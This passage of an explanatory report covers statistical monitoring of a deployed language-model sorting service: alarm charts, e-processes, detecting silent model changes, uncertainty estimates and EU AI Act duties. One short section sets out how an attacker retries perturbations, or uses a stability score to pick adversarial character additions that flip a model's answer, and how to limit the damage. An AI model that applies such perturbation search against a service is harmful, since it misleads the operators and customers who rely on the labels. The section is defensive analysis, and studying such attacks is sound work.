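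$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 6).$$

The company raises an alarm when the total $S_t$ reaches 8. On an average day, the total falls by 2 points at a flip rate of 4%, which keeps it near zero, and rises by 2 at a flip rate of 8%. If three normal days bring 5, 7 and 3 flips, the totals are 0, 1 and 0. If the rate then doubles and the next three days bring 9, 7 and 10 flips, the totals are 3, 4 and 8, and the company raises the alarm on the third day.

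The table compares this chart with two rules that use only one day's data at a time. The figures are averages, calculated assuming that messages flip independently.

| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms at 4% | Time to detect a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more flips in one day | 21 days | 1.8 days |
| 12 or more flips in one day | 1,500 days | 9.7 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 8 | 2,400 days | 4.6 days |

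The first rule is close to a daily test at the 5% level. The cumulative sum causes fewer false alarms than the strict one-day rule and takes about half as long to detect the rise. It will still cause false alarms eventually, but the company can choose roughly how often by changing the alarm level. A higher level means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

The chart also helps date the change. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), which applies a similar chart to wireless networks, treats the data after the chart's last zero as coming from the new conditions. In our example, the last zero falls on the third day, just before the flip rate doubled.

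These figures depend on knowing the normal flip rate. If it were 5% instead of 4%, the same chart would raise a false alarm about every four months. The company would need about 10,000 variants to measure a rate of 4% to within 0.4 percentage points. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) similarly criticizes classic methods for often requiring the distribution before the change to be simple or already known.

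Alarm settings can also fail when an operator switches models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cumulative-sum rule developed on conversations with GPT-4o mini. Applied unchanged to two other models, the rule detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. An operator who replaces the model should measure the normal flip rate again and reset the chart.

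### Tests that allow constant checking

Two other methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company checks the results. The first is a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned check. A 95% confidence sequence uses wider intervals, so that there is a 95% chance that the intervals at all the checks contain the true value. The company can raise an alarm when the whole interval for the flip rate lies above an agreed limit.

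The second method, an e-process, works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The company starts with an imaginary €1. Each flip multiplies its money by $0.08/0.04 = 2$, and each unchanged label multiplies it by $0.92/0.96 \approx 0.958$. If the true flip rate is 4%, the average multiplier is

$$0.04 \times 2 + 0.96 \times 0.958 = 1,$$

so the bet is fair and the company can't expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the company raises an alarm at €20. If the flip rate is 8% from the start, this takes roughly 180 variants, or about two days.

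This simple bet works badly if the change comes late. After 30 normal days, the company has almost no money left, and it would take about 24 days at a flip rate of 8% to get back to €1. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by resetting to zero whenever the sum would fall below it. Practical e-processes adjust the size of the bets to past results. Alternatively, the operator can start a new bet at intervals, but each new bet can cause a false alarm, so the operator has to divide the 5% among them.

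Li's e-process adjusts its bets in this way. It raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams and detected between 83% and 100% of the changes, depending on the dataset and the type of change. A carefully calibrated method related to the cumulative-sum chart also kept false alarms low, but it detected the subtlest change in only 8% of streams from one dataset and 40% from the other. Li designed the e-process and is the preprint's only author, so an independent comparison would be useful.

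### Adding automatic labels to human ones

An operator can calculate a flip rate without human help, but needs people to measure how often labels are wrong or how often a paraphrase has changed the meaning. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this work by having another model label most of the cases. People label a few, which shows how far off the automatic labels are. In its simplest form, the estimate is

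$$\text{error rate} = A_{\text{many}} + (H_{\text{few}} - A_{\text{few}}),$$

where $A$ is the error rate according to the automatic labels and $H$ is the rate according to people. Suppose the automatic labels put the error rate at 9% across 1,500 messages. On another 100 messages, they put it at 8%, while people find 6%. The estimate is then $9 + 6 - 8 = 7\%$. On average, this is correct even if the automatic labels are poor, but poor labels make it less precise.

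Zhang and colleagues build a confidence sequence around the average error rate since monitoring began. They raise an alarm when the sequence's lower limit exceeds the highest plausible normal rate plus a tolerance. The tolerance helps avoid alarms over harmless increases, since even these become statistically significant with enough data.

A test of this monitor used a small model that answered multiple-choice questions, with one human label and 15 automatic labels at each step. From step 200 onward, the model received questions it couldn't answer. Its true average error rate exceeded the limit at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm near step 500. With human labels alone, the alarm came near step 530. The automatic labels shortened the delay between crossing the limit and the alarm from about 250 steps to 220, or by 12%. More capable labeling models helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the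 alarm came at about step 450.

This gain is modest, even though the researchers allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Allowing only 5% would have delayed the alarms. The running average also responds slowly after a long period of low error. If the error rate is 4% for 300 days and then rises to 8%, the average takes another 100 days to exceed 5%. An operator who wants to detect recent changes should restart the average regularly or use a cumulative-sum chart.

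### Telling a changed model from changed traffic

After an alarm on live traffic, the company can look for the cause by checking the results on its fixed probe set:

| Flip rate on live messages | Results on the fixed set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | Customers' messages have changed |
| Rises | Change | The model or its settings have changed |
| Steady | Change | The model has changed, with little effect on current traffic |

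Comparing the answers one by one is more sensitive than comparing two flip rates. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of stored requests whose outcome differs between two versions of a system, and testing each version on fresh requests. A different outcome isn't necessarily a fault, since the new answer may be better. The measure also misses changes within an outcome, such as a refund offer that falls from $300 to $30.

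Some answers will differ between days because of sampling noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023, in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Suppose 30 of the company's 500 stored messages, or 6%, get a new label overnight. The model has almost certainly changed if repeats on the same day normally differ in 1% of cases, but the 6% is no evidence of a change if they normally differ in 7%.

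The direction of the changes provides more evidence. For example, 24 of the 30 changed labels might have moved to "not urgent" and 6 to "urgent". If noise alone were equally likely to move a label in either direction, it would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 700 times.

When replies are free text, the judge model that compares them may also have changed. Li's solution is to have the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Because the answers and the human scores stay the same, only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human ones.

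To test this, Li gave a judge stricter instructions partway through the streams, which made the product appear to get worse. The monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with one dataset and in all 120 with the other. These runs used 200 human-scored answers, with one scored again after every five ordinary items. In a similar test with 50 answers and a check after every 20 items, the monitor wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs with the first dataset, because the alarm about the product came before the judge's scores had provided enough evidence.

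### Unannounced changes behind the interface

A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under its old name and through the same route a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. In their documents, providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but they did not give the promised notice in either of the two cases Facchini could check.

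Changes can be slow or sudden. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day for 30 days. For most of them, the typical difference between two days' ratings of presidential actions grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap widened from 1 day to 25. For Mistral's chatbot it grew from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of one change to the system in the middle of the month. A cumulative-sum chart can detect both kinds of change, but a chart that compares each day only with the day before could miss slow ones.

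The hourly tests with the letter "x" showed that log probabilities can reveal very small changes. Chauvin and colleagues compared each 24-hour window with the one before and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They chose this high threshold because they had no confirmed changes to check against, so their count of 37 changes probably omits smaller ones.

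*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the output text, so it also works with models that no longer return log probabilities. The method uses inputs for which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that it produces the same token every time.

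They sent up to five of these inputs, three times each, to 53 endpoints every day for 23 days. They found changes that lasted at least four days at 8 endpoints. In one case, the changelog of the provider, Together AI, confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

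Requiring a change to last also prevents false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers to the same input all agree 25% of the time by chance. This would happen for all five inputs at once in about one in 1,000 checks, or every six weeks with hourly checks, but it is very unlikely to continue for days.

Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. Chauvin and colleagues cite an Anthropic infrastructure problem in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak and went undetected for weeks. At that rate, if requests reach faulty servers at random, there is a 59% chance that three probes all miss them. A few hundred stored messages would almost certainly include some affected requests, but the average result might barely change.

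A method that detects tiny changes will also detect harmless ones. The company could run this cheap test every hour and send its stored messages and their perturbed versions only when the test detects a change. It should still run the full set on a regular schedule, because the test checks only the first token.

### Many categories and perturbations

An overall score is not enough for alarms either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several components of a model's bias under an unchanged model name and found that one halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. Li found that separate monitors for each topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a single monitor for all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates.

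But separate monitors produce more false alarms. With 10 topics and 8 types of perturbation, the company has 80 flip rates to watch. Testing each one daily at the 5% level would cause about four false alarms a day. Even the cumulative-sum charts described above, one for each rate, would together raise about one false alarm a month.

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of tests, works here too. For the e-process, each of the 80 bets would have to reach $80/0.05 = €1{,}600$ instead of €20. At a flip rate of 8%, this takes about 450 variants instead of 180. The delay grows slowly with the number of tests because the money compounds. The correction remains valid when the flip rates are related, as they would be if one model update affected several topics.

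Sending 100 variants a day for each of the 80 combinations takes 8,000 calls, which would cost about $0.32 with GPT-6 Luna. Rare topics won't get 100 messages a day, so the company would have to combine those topics or test them over a longer period.

The company may accept a few false alarms in a list that staff review each morning. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits this because it limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

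$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. Everything up to that point goes on the list. With 20 tests and $q = 10\%$, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.006 and 0.03 and the rest are much larger, the first three go on the list. Bonferroni at 5% would accept only the first two. The standard version assumes that the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

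This procedure corrects for running many tests in one day but not for repeating them every day, so some false alarms will appear on the list over the year. The company could use the procedure for the morning list and reserve urgent alarms for a few categories chosen in advance, such as stolen cards and overdoses, each with its own cumulative-sum chart. If staff pick the worst of 80 flip rates and test only that one, an ordinary p-value will make a chance result look like a real change. They can avoid this by testing that category again on new messages.

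## What does an unstable answer show, and what should the operator do?

If a perturbation keeps the meaning of a message but changes its label, at least one of the two labels is wrong. The flip doesn't show which one, and a label that never flips may be wrong too. There are four cases:

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "My card was stolen" is "urgent" in every version | "My insulin hasn't come" is "not urgent" in every version, because the model treats it as an ordinary late delivery |
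| Unstable | The complaint about the double charge is "urgent", but several misspelt copies are not | A customer's misspelt complaint is "not urgent", but becomes "urgent" once the spelling is right |

Probing shows whether an answer is stable, but not whether it is correct. The late insulin case is the most dangerous because all the variants give the same wrong answer, so the monitor raises no alert.

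The flip rate does set a minimum for the error rate. Suppose the company sends one variant of each message, and a share $f$ of the pairs flip. Every flipped pair contains at least one wrong label, so

$$e_{\text{original}} + e_{\text{variant}} \ge f,$$

where the two terms on the left are the error rates for the original messages and for the variants. With a flip rate of 3%, the average of the two error rates is at least 1.5%. The flip rate sets no maximum, though, since a model that gives every message the same label never flips.

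### How well instability predicts errors

Several research groups have used rephrasing to estimate how far to trust a single answer. In an example from *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 answered "no" with a probability of 92% to the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?", although the correct answer is "yes". Asking the same question again would usually have produced the same mistake. But when the researchers paraphrased the question four times, the model answered "yes" twice.

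SPUQ turns such results into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $s(y_0, y_i)$ is the similarity between the original answer and the answer to variant $i$, and $w_i$ is the similarity between the original question and that variant, so variants closer to the original count for more. For labels, $s$ can be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the reworded complaint about the double charge has a weight of 0.9 and keeps its label, while the misspelt copy has a weight of 0.8 and gets a different label, the score is $0.9/1.7 = 0.53$.

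Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google and found that SPUQ cut calibration error by 50% on average. Calibration error is the gap between confidence scores and how often the answers are right. The benefit levelled off at about five variants, so an operator who pays for each variant may gain little from running more.

However, a lower calibration error doesn't necessarily help an operator find the wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence score of 95%, so its calibration error is 25 points. If it gave every answer 70% instead, the error would be zero, but the scores still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Part of SPUQ's improvement may be of this kind, since raising the temperature alone, which makes the answers vary more, also reduced the calibration error.

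A better measure for our purpose is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranges from 50% for guessing to 100% for perfect separation. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had three small open-weight models answer ten rephrasings of each multiple-choice question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence score. The AUROC ranged from 63% to 95%, depending on the model, the benchmark and the style of rephrasing. Their comparison baseline assigns 100% confidence to every answer, so its AUROC is necessarily 50%.

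They also explain why rephrasing might work. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's raw scores for its two best answers. With only two answers, softmax gives the better one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Each rephrasing changes the gap by a random amount $\eta$, and the answer stays the same as long as $m + \eta$ is above zero. If $\eta$ follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on zero, then

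$$P(m + \eta > 0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The share of rephrasings that keep the answer then equals the model's hidden confidence, so an operator could recover that confidence by counting labels, even though the provider no longer returns it.

This only works if the rephrasings disturb the model by the right amount. The original complaint about the double charge had a confidence of 0.81, which corresponds to a gap of 1.45, so 81% of its rephrasings should keep the label. If the rephrasings were half as disruptive, about 95% would keep it. PLR therefore depends on how disruptive the rephrasings are, and a PLR of 95% doesn't mean the label has a 95% chance of being right.

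### What a newer comparison found

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 ways of estimating confidence from text alone. The table shows the average AUROC of some of these methods on three sets of open-ended questions, with four models including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Method | How it works | AUROC |
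|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model answers once and says how sure it is | 72.2% |
| Inverse-Entropy | Compares the variation in the answers with the variation in the rephrased questions | 75.6% |
| Stated probabilities, asked once | The model lists several possible answers with a probability for each | 77.1% |
| SPUQ | Compares answers to rephrased questions | 77.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Compares answers to the same question, asked repeatedly | 78.3% |
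| Stated probabilities, asked five times | Averages the probabilities over the repeats | 82.5% |
| SteerConf | The model states its confidence under several different prompts | 82.6% |

On average, rephrasing a question did no better than repeating it, and little better than asking once for a list of probabilities, which needs far fewer calls. Rephrasing did slightly better than repeating with GPT-5-mini, where SPUQ averaged 76.9% and SelfCheckGPT 75.0%, but worse with the smallest model, Qwen3 4B. This may be because a stronger model repeats its mistakes more consistently, so repeating the question reveals less. But these gaps are small, and each comparison rests on 500 questions per dataset.

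If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with SPUQ's AUROC of 77.6% and a 5% false alarm rate catches only 28% of errors. With SteerConf's 82.6%, it catches 38%. To catch 60%, as in our earlier alarm example, it would need an AUROC of about 91%. In a service that labels 2% of its messages wrongly, only about one in ten alarms from the monitor with SPUQ's AUROC would be correct.

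This comparison used factual questions and did not include typing errors, so instability might predict wrong labels better or worse in a sorting service than it did here. The company can find out by having staff label a few hundred messages, probing the same messages, and calculating the AUROC for instability as a predictor of wrong labels.

### The harmonic test

*Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy* (Kersting, Vedala and colleagues, 2024) makes the more ambitious claim that its test can measure the trustworthiness of any model's answer in real time, without access to the model's internals.

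The idea comes from harmonic functions, which have the property that the value at any point equals the average value on a sphere around it. The researchers measure how far a model departs from this:

$$\gamma(x) = \big|\,f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ around } x\,\big|.$$

To apply the formula to text, they make ten variants of a question by adding one to three invisible control characters to the end. They embed the answers to the original question and the variants, average the ten variant embeddings, and measure the angle between this average and the embedding of the original answer. The score $\gamma$ is the sine of that angle, so it is zero when the answers never change.

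Averaging the variants before comparing them with the original can hide flips. Suppose our service's confidence in "urgent" is 0.60 for the original message, 0.30 for one variant and 0.90 for another. The variants average 0.60, so $\gamma$ is zero even though one of them flipped. The researchers partly intended this, because they want to ignore steady changes in one direction, but it makes $\gamma$ a poor measure for a service that acts on labels.

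In the human study, four annotators rated answers from ten models on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions, 100 from each of three collections, covered general knowledge, programming and common misconceptions. The researchers conclude that answers with a $\gamma$ below 0.05 are the best. On average, those answers scored only about 0.2 points higher than the same model's answers overall, and in 7 of the 30 combinations of model and collection they scored lower. For example, GPT-4o's programming answers averaged 4.36 overall and 4.13 when $\gamma$ was low, although this difference is within the margin of error.

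The paper's examples show why the relationship is weak. GPT-4 gave several contradictory wrong answers to a mathematics problem that has no definite solution, and $\gamma$ was 0.15. When the researchers asked what the inventor Martin Cooper was doing now, all the answers were acceptable but worded differently, and $\gamma$ was 0.27. ChatGPT always answered "Gates" to a riddle about a former mayor and billionaire called Bill, and $\gamma$ was zero even though the intended answer was Haslam.

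Kersting and colleagues also set the temperature to zero to eliminate randomness, which doesn't work reliably on shared servers. Their procedure doesn't repeat any question unchanged, so some of the variation they measured may not have come from the added characters. The test needs ten extra calls per question. Kersting and colleagues suggest using a single variant for live traffic, which would find large changes but miss many smaller ones.

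### Answers that should have changed

The riddle also illustrates the opposite of a flip, an answer that stays the same when it should change. "Gates" fits every clue except "former mayor", so ChatGPT would be making this error if it also answered "Gates" with those two words removed.

In our service, swaps that should change the label, such as insulin for vitamin C, can catch this kind of mistake. If the company includes such swaps in the monitor, it can report both the flip rate, which is the share of harmless changes that alter the label, and the missed-change rate, which is the share of changes that should alter the label but don't.

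Lowering the flip rate can raise the missed-change rate, and vice versa. Suppose engineers tell the model to ignore small differences in wording. The flip rate falls from 4% to 1%, but the missed-change rate rises from 5% to 20% because the model now overlooks words such as "insulin" and "not". A monitor that tracked only flips would report an improvement. It makes sense to set a limit for each rate and reject any change to the service that pushes either rate above its limit.

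### Why a high score doesn't stop an attacker

PLR describes a random perturbation, but an attacker can keep trying until one works. If 3% of variants flip independently, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%.$$

Cutting the flip rate to 1% lowers the chance of at least one flip in 50 attempts to 39%, and cutting it to 0.1% lowers that chance to 5%. In practice, flips are not spread evenly across messages, so some answers will stay the same through all 50 attempts and others will change almost immediately.

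A stability score can guide an attack as well as a defense, because an attacker can use it to choose which changes to keep instead of searching at random. Kersting and colleagues added random characters to a question and kept the additions that made the answer less stable. ChatGPT at first correctly explained that there are six types of quark, but after one round it claimed that there are nine.

The company can limit the damage by restricting repeated attempts from the same account and by not letting one label trigger anything expensive. A customer who gets into the fast queue by trickery only takes a few minutes of the company's time, but the same trick loses the company money if it produces a refund. The payment software should therefore check the refund against the order records, whatever label the model assigns.

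### Responding to one unstable message

When a label is unstable, the company can start with the cheapest of several responses. Wang and Zhang list some common ones: declining to answer, checking the answer against an outside source, and passing the question to a stronger model or a human expert. They tested how good the confidence scores are but did not measure how much an operator gains by acting on them.

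When typing errors cause the flips, the operator can label both the original message and a spell-corrected copy, and treat a disagreement as a warning. This is safer than relying on the corrected copy alone because, as we saw, an ordinary spell-checker helped with some errors and made others worse, and a small language model changed facts while repairing the text. Labelling both doubles the number of sorting calls, and the correction software should leave amounts, dates and product names alone.

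Voting over several variants helps only if the model is usually right about the message. If each of five variants independently has an 80% chance of getting the right label, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the model give a wrong label more consistently.

The evidence suggests that an operator who takes a vote over several answers should repeat the same question rather than rephrase it. In Wang and Zhang's tests, combining five answers to the same question raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 points. When Yang and colleagues took the most common answer over ten rephrasings, accuracy fell in 34 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and rephrasing style. For Mistral 7B on the ARC-Challenge science questions, it dropped from 74% to between 53% and 62%. The small models wrote their own rephrasings, and the researchers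 suspect that some of these destroyed the meaning. A better paraphraser might do less harm, but the operator would have to test it first.

A majority vote also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The company could instead call a message "urgent" if any of five variants gets that label. This would catch many urgent messages with unstable labels. But if 1% of the variants of the 95,000 non-urgent messages flip to "urgent", it could also put up to 4,750 extra messages a day into the fast queue. There are 5,000 urgent messages a day, so the fast queue could almost double.

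Asking the customer can settle cases that more probing can't, because the customer knows whether the rent is due tomorrow. One short question, such as "Do you need an answer today?", may be enough. But asking delays the message until the customer replies, and some never will, so the company needs a default for unanswered messages. Customers will also learn that "yes" gets faster service. If a message may describe an overdose, the company shouldn't wait for a reply.

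The model can also abstain, which in our service means putting the message in a third queue labeled "unsure" that staff still have to sort. If instability catches 28% of the errors with a 5% false alarm rate, the queue gets about 5,460 messages a day. At a minute each, staff would spend 91 hours sorting them and would correct 560 labels.

A second model is much cheaper than staff. At the October 2026 prices given earlier, sending those 5,460 messages to GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $9 a day, compared with $160 for using it to sort every message. Wang and Zhang cite Xue and colleagues' finding that even a weaker second model can add useful information about whether an answer is right. But two models may have learned the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the models disagree, a person can decide.

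### Who waits longer

Any extra check can delay some customers more than others. Suppose a tenth of customers often misspell words or write in a second language, and the monitor flags 15% of their messages and 4% of everyone else's. If all customers write equally often, 100,000 messages would include 1,500 flagged messages from the first group and 3,600 from the rest, so the first group would face 29% of the delays.

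With a single alarm threshold, the false alarm rate might be 5% overall but 12% for one group and 4% for another. Gaps like this are plausible, since typing errors hurt the Qwen models about three times as much in Bengali as in English.

A separate threshold for each group would equalize the false alarm rates, but the monitor would then miss more errors in the group with less stable labels. Customers in that group would get fewer unnecessary checks but more wrong labels, which may well be worse.

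A better solution is to make the check fast. The company could have staff read unstable messages before the rest of the slow queue, so that a false alarm delays the customer by a few minutes at most. It should also record waiting times by language and, where the law allows, by other groups it has reason to worry about, because flip rates alone won't show who waited.

### Repairing the service

When many messages become unstable at once, the company should look for a common cause, because checking them one by one takes a lot of work. If the fixed probe set shows that the model has changed, the company can go back to the earlier version if the provider still offers it. The earlier version may handle other messages worse, so the company should compare both versions on the same probe set before switching. If customers' messages have changed instead, going back won't help.

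Revising the prompt (the instructions that the company sends with each message) is quick and needs no help from the provider. If the model often overlooks deadlines with typing errors in them, the engineers could add misspelt examples and tell the model to look for dates. However, each revision can make the model worse on other messages, so they should test it on the hidden part of the probe set and on pairs whose labels should differ. Longer instructions also make every call more expensive.

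The most reliable fix may be to stop using the model for the affected category. If its labels for stolen-card reports are unstable, the company can send every message filed under that topic on the contact form straight to staff. At 20 reports a day, this takes about 20 minutes of staff time. It protects only customers who choose the right topic, and it becomes expensive for common categories. But it takes effect immediately, and the company can reverse it once the model passes the tests again.

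### Who sets the acceptable flip rate

Statistics can show whether a flip rate is above 1%, but at first the company has to decide for itself whether 1% is acceptable. It helps to start from the harm that flips cause. Suppose the company decides that typing errors should send no more than 10 urgent messages a day to the slow queue. If 1,000 urgent messages a day contain typing errors, the flip rate for those messages should be at most 1%.

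The people who choose this limit save money if it is loose, while the customers bear the risk. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority should decide instead, at least for high-risk systems. Levy is also one of the developers of RoMA. The proposal has two stages:

1. The authority publicly fixes an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and the range of input changes $\varepsilon$ that the system has to withstand.
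2. The developer uses RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if this limit is no higher than $\delta$.

They compare $\delta$ to a speed limit, which also implies that society accepts a certain number of accidents. Aviation already sets such a limit, at one catastrophic failure in a billion operating hours. The developer would have to repeat the test after any significant update or change in how the system is used. If conditions go beyond $\varepsilon$ while the system is running, a monitor should switch it to a safe fallback. For our service, this could mean forwarding messages in untested languages to staff.

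For systems that can fail in several ways, Levy and Perl weight each failure rate by how often the condition occurs:

$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_i \omega_i\, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta.$$

If 20% of messages contain typing errors and the answers to 6% of those flip, while 5% contain stray formatting and the answers to 2% of those flip, the total is $0.20 \times 0.06 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1.3\%$. The total can be low even when one category has a high failure rate, so an authority would probably also need a separate limit for each category.

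Separating the value judgment from the measurement is a good idea. A developer who has to meet a published limit can't choose an easier one after seeing the results, and a second laboratory can repeat the test.

The evidence that RoMA can do the measuring is much weaker. The paper's case study is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion, but it reports no test results. The researchers call it a proof of concept and say that a full validation would need a real deployed system. They also suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to work out the sample size in advance. For a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence, this gives

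$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}.$$

At a billion tests a second, this would take about 73 years. The aviation limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the limit for each image would have to be far lower.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the sample may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which would make the score too high, and that the certificate doesn't cover attackers, fairness, or inputs outside the tested range. They also accept that RoMA can't support a formal certificate when confidence scores fail the normality test, as those of language models often do on typing errors.

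One of their remedies is to redefine $\varepsilon$ to cover a kind of perturbation that passes the test more often, such as word substitutions instead of typing errors, and to mark typing errors as uncertified. For a service whose customers type on phones, this would certify the changes that are easy to analyze but not the most common ones. Their other remedy, testing every possible change, works for one wrong letter but quickly becomes impractical with several.

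With a rented model, an unannounced update could also make the certificate invalid without the company knowing.

An authority could keep the first stage and replace RoMA with counting flips, which needs no confidence scores. To show with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 1%, the company could send one variant of each of 1,000 messages and pass if no more than 4 answers flip. But a service with a true flip rate of 0.5% would pass only about 44% of the time, so a company would want either a larger sample or a flip rate well below the limit.

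### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime, but the Act sets no acceptable flip rate. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the systems, and must resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Levy and Perl point out that the article doesn't say what evidence would prove that a system meets these requirements.

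Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up monitoring after release, in proportion to the risks and following a written plan. The provider has to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the law's requirements. In the Act, the "provider" is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. This could be the company that built the sorting service rather than the one that rents out the model.

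Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that sort emergency calls or emergency patients, and many systems used in hiring and law enforcement. A system that sorts an ordinary customer-service queue probably isn't high-risk. The same model with almost the same instructions could therefore fall under these duties in one service and not in another.

According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

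A record of flip rates, alarms and repairs could be part of the evidence for both articles, but it wouldn't be enough alone because it doesn't show how often the answers were right. A company that expects to need such evidence in December 2027 should start measuring well before then, because it can't measure a model's normal flip rate after the provider has replaced the model.
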